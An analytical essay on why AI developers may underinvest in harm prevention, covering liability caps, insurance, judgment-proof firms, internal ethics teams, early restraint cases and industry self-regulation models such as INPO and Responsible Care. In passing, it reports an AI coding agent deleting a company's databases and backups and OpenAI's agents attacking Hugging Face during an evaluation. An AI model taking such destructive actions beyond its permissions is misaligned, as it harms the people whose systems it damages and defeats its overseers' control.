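In the last row, even a company that pays for all the harm releases the flawed program. Whether that is bad for the public depends on what customers would do if the company delayed the release to repair the program. If they would buy an equally good program from a rival, the company would lose profit but the public would lose very little, so the repair is still worth making. If they would have to go without something useful, the public would lose more from the delay, and an early release may be the right choice. A race between AI developers can increase the profit each of them loses by delaying without increasing the public's loss.

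Anderson finished his paper in September 2001, four months before Gates's memo on security. By then Microsoft had won the market for desktop software, so pausing development no longer risked losing it to Apple. That fits Anderson's account, but the computer worms of summer 2001 explain the timing at least as well.

Competition can also discourage prevention when the cost of prevention is fixed. Suppose ten companies each have 100,000 users and the same flaw in their products. The flaw is expected to do $100,000 of harm at each company, so none of them would spend $300,000 on a repair even if it bore all of that harm. A single repair shared among them would prevent $1 million of harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that AI safety research is often like this, because its upfront costs are high and competitors benefit from the results.

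### Limits on what a company can owe

A court that made the company pay for all the harm would solve the original problem, but contracts and statutes often limit what victims can recover. Software licenses commonly cap damages at roughly the price of the product. If the program in the example sold for $10, a user who lost $50 could recover $10 at most. The company would then bear no more than 20 percent of the harm, too little to justify the repair. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds that companies selling legal help from AI frequently limit their liability by contract. Many of their customers turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer, so they are badly placed to fight such terms. But a license binds only the people who accept it, so it doesn't protect a company against claims by bystanders.

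In the United States, Section 230, a provision of a 1996 federal law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. It lets a site remove some harmful posts without becoming liable for those it misses, but it also means that sites often don't have to compensate the people those posts harm. It did not prevent the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube, which concerned addiction to the apps rather than a particular post. AI companies may be less protected because they contribute materially to the content themselves, according to a Moody's report cited in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

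A company can also escape part of its liability for harm if it doesn't have enough money to pay. Shavell analyzed this formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 in assets loses no more from a $100,000 judgment than from a $30,000 one. In Shavell's larger example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can't lose more than it has.

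Liability gives a company less reason to prevent harm that could strike all its users at once and exceed its assets. In the example so far, the flaw affects users separately, so about 20,000 of them lose $50 each and the total is always close to $1 million. Suppose instead that the flaw has a 2 percent chance of costing all one million users $50 each, and otherwise costs them nothing. The expected harm is still $1 million, but if the harm occurs, it totals $50 million. A company with $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is 2 percent of $10 million, or $200,000. It will not spend $300,000 on the repair, even if the law holds it liable for all the harm. The repair would be worth its price only to a company with more than $15 million in assets.

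In Shavell's general version, a company chooses an amount *x* to spend on care, and an accident that causes harm *h* then happens with probability *p*(*x*). The best choice for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, which means spending until another dollar of care reduces the expected harm by only a dollar. A company whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* instead minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y*, so it stops sooner, and if *y* is small enough it spends nothing. (This assumes that the company cares only about its average outcome.) The problem is milder when the law holds a company liable only for negligence, because a company that takes proper care then owes nothing.

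Trout reports strong evidence for this effect in studies of environmental liability. But he also describes a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a bankrupt company loses its future profits as well as its present assets. If the company with $10 million also expected $20 million in future profits, it would have $30 million at stake and an expected loss of $600,000, so it would repair the flaw. In the same model, a company takes even less care if it is more likely to fail for lack of profit than because of a lawsuit, as many start-ups are.

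### Reputation, large customers, insurance and lawsuits

The 10 percent in the example was an assumption, and many companies bear a much larger share. Akerlof observed that a brand name lets customers retaliate by refusing to buy from the company again. This works well if customers notice the harm, know which product caused it and can go elsewhere.

Large customers can demand safety before they buy. Trout says that AI developers practically need general liability and cyber insurance to do business with large companies. A bank or hospital can also run its own tests and refuse a license that caps damages too low. But its purchasing managers may have other priorities. Anderson notes that managers often buy products they know to be defective from big-name suppliers, because nobody is likely to fire them for it.

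Insurers have a financial reason to reduce accidents, and sometimes they do. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates vehicles for crash safety and develops safer designs. But insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else will pay for the harm. Shavell showed that the result depends on whether the insurer can see how careful its customer is. An insurer can easily check that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device and lower the premium accordingly. If it cannot judge how well the plant trains its operators, the plant has less reason to train them. Companies with few assets tend to buy too little cover when they can choose. For an owner with $30,000, seven tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would pay for losses that the owner could not have covered. Compulsory insurance addresses this, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and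 compulsory liability insurance*, finds that it can also make companies careless when insurers cannot see how careful they are.

Insurers do not yet agree on how to treat AI. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes a standard clause, in use since January 2026, that lets American insurers exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, cover AI explicitly, though often for much less than the policy's main limit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Even then, cover may depend on an intruder being involved, and there was none in April 2026 when an AI coding agent used valid credentials to delete a software company's databases and backups in nine seconds. However, Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) holds that many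 existing policies still cover losses involving AI.

Lawsuits work best when the victim has lost a lot and can show what caused the loss. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, reports that Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google. The company alleges that an AI summary in Google's search results described a nonexistent lawsuit against it, and that customers canceled contracts after reading it. If this is true, Wolf River knows who harmed it and has lost enough to justify hiring lawyers. A $50 loss would not justify that expense, although a class action can combine many small claims when the victims know who harmed them.

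### Rare, very large and untraceable harms

These incentives work reasonably well for harms that are frequent, moderate in size and easy to trace, especially when they fall on customers. Rare harms are harder to deter because a careless company usually goes years without causing one. If carelessness brings a 2 percent chance of disaster each year, the company still has an 82 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. Customers and insurers who judge it by that record can't tell it from a careful rival, so they have no reason to reward the rival for spending money on prevention.

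Very large harms can cost more than anyone is able to pay. Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could almost certainly survive a $20 billion judgment, but that many start-ups could not. His figures date from mid-2025. An insurer quoted in Hindustan Times said that by late 2026 the largest AI companies could afford billions of dollars in cover, but that cover on that scale did not exist. Munich Re, for example, limits its policy for errors by AI models to $50 million. The insurer and Trout, who also works for a company that sells AI insurance, both have an interest in describing a shortage. Trout's $20 billion is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not an estimate of the damage AI could do, so a company that could survive such a judgment can still be unable to pay for a worse disaster.

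Insurers also depend on accidents happening separately. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims arising from one AI provider's mistake. Governments often pay for disasters that nobody else can cover, and a company that expects to be rescued has less reason to prevent a disaster. Some people in the AI industry have already asked for a federal backstop.

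Developers don't pay for harms that nobody can trace to them. The FBI recorded $893 million in reported losses from AI-enabled fraud in 2025, and a victim tricked by a cloned voice will rarely know which company's model produced it. Even when the cause is known, the developer doesn't always pay. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) considers who would pay after an event like the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The victim's cyber policy may well cover its losses, but a developer's policies might not cover its liability, and someone suing under those policies would generally have to show that the developer had done something wrong.

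Trout doubts that liability alone explains how leading AI companies behave. He thinks neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash ready for an accident. This is only his intuition, but if he is right, making these companies pay for all the harm they cause would change their decisions less than the arithmetic implies.

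## Why early responsibility is hard inside a company

Even a company that expected to pay for every harm it caused could prevent only the harms it foresaw, and only if someone had the authority to delay a product over them. Companies often fail to foresee the harms or give no one that authority.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

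*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted how cars would affect the air or social life. Today anyone can see those effects, but changing the car means also changing the other technologies that have grown up around it.

More research before release only partly solves this. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, use it on a larger scale and build it into social and economic life. A company that refused to release a product until it knew all its effects would never release it. Facebook, for example, could observe how political parties adapted to its 2018 ranking formula only after introducing it.

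Collingridge thought that attempts to predict better would fail. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply, and undo at little expense. For example, a developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it the same day, but one that has published the model's weights, the numbers that define it, cannot recall the copies. Collingridge also recommended keeping several technologies available so that society doesn't depend on one. Genus and Stirling add that a system of many small units leaves more options open than one with a few very large units and expensive infrastructure.

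Croy objects that flexibility costs money. How much a developer should spend on it depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can know. If the mistakes are trivial, the money is wasted. If the problem is urgent, as in the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach may be more reasonable. But Croy thinks ignorance is rarely complete. In 1990 people could forecast the effects of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of petrol cars. When knowledge is partial, he suggests developing several alternatives and making sure that some are easy to correct.

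Croy's point about partial knowledge limits how far the dilemma excuses companies for acting late. Microsoft had years of warnings it could have acted on before the worms of 2001, and so did Facebook in Myanmar.

In 2013 Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published a framework for "responsible innovation", intended to improve foresight and the ability to change course. They said innovators should explore what their work might lead to without claiming to predict it (anticipation), listen to the public and others with a stake in the outcome (inclusion), question their own purposes and assumptions (reflexivity), and change direction in response to what they learn (responsiveness).

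Their main example was a British research project on cooling the planet with particles in the upper atmosphere. To test the equipment, the scientists planned to spray water from a balloon one kilometre up. The public research council funding the project would allow the flight only after an independent panel had reviewed it. The panel asked for more work first, including more discussion with the public, and the scientists later called the flight off.

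A company with a launch date is in a very different position from the balloon project, which had no customers waiting and needed the research council's permission. Consulting the public about an unreleased product also reveals it to competitors. Responsiveness requires someone with the power to change the plan, and Genus and Stirling criticize the literature on responsible innovation for paying little attention to this kind of power. They report that public consultations have often remained marginal while other people made the main commitments elsewhere.

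### Who can stop a launch

Three interview studies describe how technology companies make these decisions. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people who handled ethics, officially or as a personal mission, at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a substantial presence in California. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people working on responsible AI at 19 organizations. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, four of them with machine learning staff who did not specialize in ethics.

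In the companies that Ali and colleagues studied, product managers largely decided whether an ethics review would happen because they controlled the schedule and the staff. Ethics workers could recommend changes but usually could not require them. One former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when doing so got in the way of a launch. Product teams were mostly friendly and agreed that the concerns mattered, but said they had no time to address them before launch. Executives had set the launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations.

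Teams also tended to ask for advice late, for example after they had trained a model and were about to deploy it. Ethics workers told Ali and colleagues that teams welcomed their advice much more at the design stage, when it could still shape the product. This is Collingridge's dilemma within a single product cycle. Changes are easy at the design stage, but there is no trained model to test, and once there is one, fixing it may mean missing the launch. Early advice therefore has to rely on experience with similar products.

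Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups independently recommended a power to veto AI systems. They wanted many people to have it, from individual employees with whistleblower protection to oversight committees, outside investors and board members, and no other consideration to override it. But if many people can each stop a product, the most cautious person decides, and useful products may never appear. A company could reduce that risk by giving the veto to one committee that must explain its reasons, though the committee would then need protection from the executives whose products it blocks.

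Ali and colleagues use the sociological term "decoupling" for gaps among an organization's formal policies, its daily practice and the results. They think it describes these companies better than "ethics washing" does, because some ethics workers did change products. Their success depended on finding a sympathetic manager or a persuasive ally, so one team might fix a problem that another ignored.

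Formal procedures can also make a problem look acceptable. Metcalf and colleagues borrow the idea of "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. NASA's engineers and managers followed careful risk procedures, but over time those procedures allowed them to carry on despite repeated signs of trouble. NASA at least knew which losses were intolerable, such as the death of a crew. Metcalf and colleagues found no equivalent limit in technology companies. AI developers have since tried to set one by adopting capability thresholds.

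### What counts as success, and who takes the risk

Many technology companies direct their staff toward a few numbers, such as revenue, monthly users or time spent on a site. Employees who improve those numbers get promoted. An ethics worker who prevents a harm has nothing comparable to show, because the harm never happens.

Ali and colleagues interviewed a former intern at a company that depended on user engagement. His team had to find evidence that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company kept doing what increased engagement. Other interviewees said engineers asked what fairness score a model had to reach, perhaps 80 or 85 percent, but there was often no answer in the law or in research.

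Ethics workers adapted by talking about money or quality. Some of those Rakova and colleagues interviewed argued that fixing a problem was much cheaper before launch than after, or asked in meetings what would happen if the investigative news outlet ProPublica found out. One woman told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This works when the safer product is also the better one, but not when safety lowers the metric the team is trying to raise.

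However, product teams may overestimate that conflict. A trust and safety worker told Ali and colleagues that teams often feared his suggestions would make their models less accurate, but that he had not seen this happen in practice. If he is right, companies sometimes refuse changes that would have had little effect on accuracy.

Much of the burden of raising a concern falls on the employee who raises it. In the study by Rakova and colleagues, 11 of the 26 practitioners did this work as volunteers outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone. Volunteers had trouble getting credit in performance reviews, and some risked their advancement by investigating models about to be deployed. Organizations in the study acted mostly in response to outside pressure, especially bad press, though a few had set up regular reviews before launch.

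The trust and safety worker had founded the ethics work at his previous company, and he left because he expected to become its whistleblower. If something went wrong near a launch, he would be the one to notice and have to tell the team to stop, but he lacked the seniority to make that decision and would have no protection if he spoke up. Several people told Ali and colleagues that employees from marginalized groups faced this kind of pressure more often. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on, and the intern had three bosses in three months.

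All three studies drew mainly on people who cared about ethics, and such people may overrate the reviews they wanted. Those with the most to tell may also have stayed silent. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 professionals, many of whom declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. They did interview one director outside the field, whose part of the company academics had repeatedly criticized for racial bias in its algorithms. He said his company was well managed and that he had never needed its fairness team.

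Interviews cannot establish how often companies stop a harmful product in time. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about the products they decided not to launch, so other companies copy responses to public failures and learn little from unpublicized successes. But 80 percent of the algorithm auditors in a survey cited by Ali and colleagues had made recommendations that nobody implemented, which is consistent with the interviews.

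### The breakup of ethics and safety teams

Three companies lost or dissolved teams that were supposed to raise such concerns. At Google, Timnit Gebru co-led a group on the ethics of AI. In late 2020 managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. She said Google then fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation and that the paper ignored relevant research. Two months later Google dismissed the group's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, accusing her of moving confidential files out of the company. The group continued as part of a larger one under a new head.

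Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society team in March 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 people. The team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles, had shrunk from about thirty members in 2020 to seven after a reorganization in October 2022. The newsletter Platformer reported that a vice president told staff at the time that Microsoft's top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers. Microsoft replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams.

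In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to study how to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research.

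Spreading ethics or safety staff among other teams is reasonable, because people who work alongside a product team can give advice at the design stage, when interviewees said it was most useful. But they then usually report to a manager who has to meet the launch date, and they lose colleagues who would support their objections. Outsiders also find it harder to see whether the work continues. The loss of a team is therefore weak evidence that a company's products became less safe, but it shows how easily executives can remove a check that exists only with their permission.

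### Four cases of early restraint

Scientists and companies have sometimes held back before they were sure of the danger. In July 1974, the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers worldwide to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, though nobody had seen this happen. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones.

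The general pause lasted about seven months, and researchers appear to have observed it. The US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into formal guidelines in 1976, and loosened them over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear. This was close to Collingridge's advice, because strict rules were easy to relax, while an escaped organism might have been impossible to recall. The scientists lost time, and some had to wait for better laboratories. But few companies had yet invested in the technique, no product launch had to be delayed, and many of the researchers depended on the same public funder. Critics complained that the scientists had defined the problem narrowly, leaving out biological weapons and wider ethical questions.

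In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject, in stages. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a small version in February. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The danger may have been smaller than OpenAI had feared, or the delay may have helped people prepare, and the evidence doesn't show which.

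The nine-month delay cost OpenAI little money because it had no product based on the model to sell. But researchers who wanted to study the full version accused the company of hype. By August two graduate students had built a similar model using about $50,000 worth of computing, so OpenAI alone could not have kept the capability from spreading for much longer. With its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights private and sold access. This let it watch for misuse and cut off customers, but it also meant that OpenAI now made money by withholding the model.

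The facial recognition pauses of June 2020 were less clearly proactive. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that judged a person's sex from a photograph. The worst system misclassified about 35 percent of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. The pauses came only after the police killing of George Floyd set off protests across the United States. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon barred police from using its system for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to American police until a national law governed the technology.

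Amazon later extended its ban indefinitely, so this restraint outlasted the publicity. The companies also gave up fairly little revenue. Microsoft said it was not selling facial recognition to American police departments anyway, and this market was a tiny part of all three companies' business. In 2023 IBM signed a contract to provide the British government with a biometric system that included facial matching, and said this did not conflict with its promise because the system was not for mass surveillance. Specialist firms such as Clearview AI went on selling to the police, so the pauses changed who supplied the technology more than whether police could use it.

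Google lost more by holding back its chatbots. It had built conversational models well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed it to let the public use one. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, executives refused, partly because the program did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google therefore had both foresight and people with the authority to refuse, but the engineers left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots later drew lawsuits from the families of teenagers who had killed themselves.

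Google also had commercial reasons for caution. People trusted its search results, so a chatbot that made things up could damage its reputation more than a start-up's. A chatbot that answered questions directly might also reduce clicks on search advertisements. But once ChatGPT became popular, waiting threatened Google's search business too. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain in March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal that licensed Character.AI's technology and brought Shazeer back.

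Google gave up its caution when competition from a rival made waiting expensive. In 2026, however, some frontier developers accepted costly delays even though their rivals were close behind.

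## When other industries have governed themselves

Google's restraint with chatbots was one company's decision, so a single rival could make it too expensive to maintain. An industry can try to avoid this by agreeing on common rules and having members monitor one another. According to Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, such codes have appeared only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

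Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, discusses how self-regulation can go wrong. Some firms may free-ride, careless ones may join to hide their records, and members may sign the rules but do little to follow them. The nuclear power and chemical industries are good places to look for these failures because both have long records of accidents or pollution.

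### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the American companies that ran reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees recounts what followed and judges it a surprising success. The title refers to the companies' belief that another accident at any plant could ruin them all.

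The Price-Anderson Act also tied reactor owners together financially by requiring all of them to contribute to compensation when an accident costs more than the damaged plant's own insurance covers. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is scornful of the federal regulator, thinks this is why the industry acted so fast. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, so membership is voluntary only in theory.

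INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced people from other plants. The team watches how the staff work and compares it with INPO's standards. The industry helps to draft those standards, but INPO has the final word, according to a presentation by Wallace. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its influence partly to its briefings for chief executives and to the numerical grade it gives after each visit, which can affect a plant's insurance rates. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a yearly conference where chief executives see a ranking from best to worst in a closed session. The executive at the bottom is in a room with others whose companies would suffer from an accident at his plant.

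INPO does not publish its grades. Secrecy makes it easier for inspectors to be blunt and for staff to admit mistakes, but the public cannot check whether the inspectors were tough enough.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities and that the industry had not meant it to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator. But the NRC can close a plant, and INPO can tell the NRC what it has found. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* says INPO had reported plants to the NRC twice by 2000. The NRC then inspected the plants itself and in one case ordered a shutdown.

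The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed the limits of private pressure. INPO had criticized the plant to its owner for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board of directors that top management was to blame, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

American reactors have run better since INPO began. They produced less than 60 percent of the electricity they could have in 1980, and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor to fewer than one. Wolak and Taylor, who compared the regulation of risk in nuclear power and finance, count INPO among the reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success.

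It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Nearly every company joined at the same time, so there are no similar plants outside the program to compare with. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and companies with good records later bought plants from weaker ones. Reactor meltdowns are so rare that several decades without one would not prove much either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel, damage that both INPO and the NRC had missed.

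The oil industry considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. INPO's leaders testified to the presidential commission on the spill (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*). The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told reporters that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The next year, the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbies for oil companies, whereas INPO works only on nuclear safety.

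### Responsible Care and pollution

American chemical makers adopted the Responsible Care program after the Bhopal disaster. Most chemical companies did not join, so researchers could compare members with non-members, which they could not do in nuclear power. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were large and owned about a third of the industry's plants.

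The program's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but each decided by how much. King and Lenox remark that a plan to use less office paper could have satisfied the rule. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the trade association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

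To find out whether members polluted less, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, counting a pound of arsenic the same as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release, and tracked whether each company was moving above or below that level.

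Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business, and they improved more slowly than nonmembers after the program began. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies joined or left during those years. Their results are so better evidence that the program did not help than that it did harm. They also note that members may have reported their emissions more carefully.

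The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, nonmembers reduced their emissions faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention to companies outside it. They also point out that the association was protecting the industry's reputation, which it could do by changing what people believed about pollution as well as by reducing pollution.

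Simply comparing members with nonmembers can mislead, because companies choose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems join to learn from the others, the program will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this partly by using information about a company's other plants. Suppose Dow Chemical is under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. That gives Dow more reason to join, but it does not directly change what its plant in Louisiana releases. If pollution at plants like the one in Louisiana still varies with how likely their companies are to join, membership is a plausible cause. This reasoning fails if a cleaner process developed for New Jersey spreads to Louisiana, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical tests for that kind of problem.

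Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that members' plants released 15.9 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of nonmembers. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the difference equaled about four years of reductions. The size of the effect is uncertain, however. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier manuscript by the same researchers, used a smaller sample and mostly found no effect, though some versions of the analysis showed a rise of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution per employee. Neither study found that the program reduced pollution on average.

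### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favorable result when they studied accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* They looked at 2,963 plants over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in the hospital. Members had 1.59 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 for nonmembers, but members may have been running more dangerous plants to begin with.

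To correct for this, the researchers used the share of a company's pollution made up of hazardous air pollutants. Federal law required companies to cut these anyway, so a company that released a lot of them could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. Equipment that cleans the air leaving a plant does not stop a worker from falling or a tank from exploding. With this correction, they estimated that the program prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a 69 percent reduction.

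That number passes only a lenient test of statistical significance, and the estimate for fatal accidents fails even that. A simpler method that matched similar plants gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The main estimate also implies that without the program, members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants, nearly four times the actual rate at other companies. The corresponding figure for accidents that involved process failures or breaches related to the program's codes is 6.70. The two figures cannot both be right, because those accidents are a subset of all accidents. The program may well have reduced accidents, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

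Finger and Gamper-Rabindran suggest why the same program might reduce accidents but not pollution. Preventing accidents lowers a company's insurance and liability costs, and much of it requires only managers' attention. Workers also have their own reasons to cooperate. Cutting pollution often means buying new equipment or redesigning a process, and reducing chemicals that the law does not restrict may earn the company nothing. If they are right, the program worked where members already stood to gain but needed a push from their peers.

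In 2005 the trade association made outside certification compulsory. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, compared accidents at 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010 and found that neither certification nor membership itself had a significant effect. They suggest that the benefit of membership may have been limited to the program's early years, or that other companies had caught up.

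Certification seems to have done more to reduce pollution. Li and colleagues cite an analysis by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that, relative to other companies, members first raised their pollution, then cut it by more than that once outsiders had to certify them. Tuck School of Business also reports newer research in which members had become more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic waste. It adds that the industry resisted the original criticism before introducing outside verification and a way to discipline members. If these findings are right, outside checks helped most where companies had the least reason of their own to comply.

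### Inspections, threats and ratings

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations, and some plants promise to do this. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when such promises led to better conduct.

Plants were more likely to keep their promise when regulators heavily inspected them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties. Plants with bad records were also significantly less likely to follow through, which suggests that self-regulation may not reform the worst companies.

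A company that expects a penalty may promise whatever will satisfy the regulator, while one that expects regular inspections knows that an empty promise will be discovered. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that self-regulation works because government might impose something harsher. Short and Toffel's results suggest that a threat aimed at a particular company can produce promises it does not keep, but they do not rule out that the general prospect of a law can change how a whole industry behaves.

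In *Can Self-Regulation Save Digital Platforms?*, Cusumano, Gawer and Yoffie (2021) compare internet platforms with older industries such as film and video games. They argue that companies are more willing to restrain themselves when government credibly threatens to act, and that platforms should do so before they lose the public's trust. Their evidence is a set of histories, so they cannot separate the effect of the threat from the effects of other events at the time.

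American video game publishers created an age-rating system in 1994, while senators were threatening to impose one. The FTC later sent teenagers into shops alone to try to buy games rated for ages 17 and over. In 2000, 85 percent succeeded, and by 2012 only 13 percent did. But asking a customer's age is a small burden on a shop, and anyone can send in a teenager to check whether it does.

### Five conditions, applied to frontier AI

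These cases suggest five conditions that help self-regulation work. No study cited here tested all five together, and nuclear power, the industry that best met them, is only one case.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals before 2005 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member's failure damages all | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| The industry has few members | Met | Unmet | Partly met |
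| Others can see how members behave | Met for INPO and the NRC | Partly met | Partly met |
| Members face real sanctions | Met | Unmet | Unmet |
| Government credibly threatens to act | Met | Partly met | Partly met |

AI developers partly meet this condition. A disaster at one would probably bring political trouble for all of them. Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities about two months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which is at least consistent with a sense of shared danger. But nothing like the Price-Anderson Act makes developers pay for one another's accidents, and customers who stop trusting one developer can move to another, so a rival's failure could be good for business.

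There are few leading developers. Thomas expects that a regulatory body for frontier AI would have perhaps a dozen members, while the financial body it would be modelled on has more than 3,000. When he wrote in April 2026, every major developer except xAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that coordinates work on risk. But the industry only partly meets this condition, because membership is optional and Chinese developers could stay outside any American body.

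A small group also cooperates more easily when its members are not rivals. King and Lenox note that government regulation limited competition among nuclear utilities, so a utility had little to lose by teaching another how to run a safer plant. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers. Even INPO now has to deal with newcomers. Jeff Place, who works for INPO, says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that INPO has had little communication with some new reactor companies, many of them designing very small reactors.

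Visibility is partly met because outsiders can test a model once a developer has released it. They see much less of what happens earlier, such as the internal evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Thomas points out that many details of training and safety testing are trade secrets or known only to insiders. Outsiders also lack figures comparable across companies and years, like those in the Toxic Release Inventory. The safety practices that some states require developers to publish are closer to Responsible Care's codes, since they describe what a company does more than the results.

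Sanctions are the condition that AI self-regulation most clearly fails to meet. The Frontier Model Forum has no legal authority and cannot make a company join, and the Joint Commitment came without an enforcement mechanism. INPO had no legal authority either, but a utility that ignored it risked higher insurance rates and a visit from the NRC. An AI developer that ignores its peers faces neither risk.

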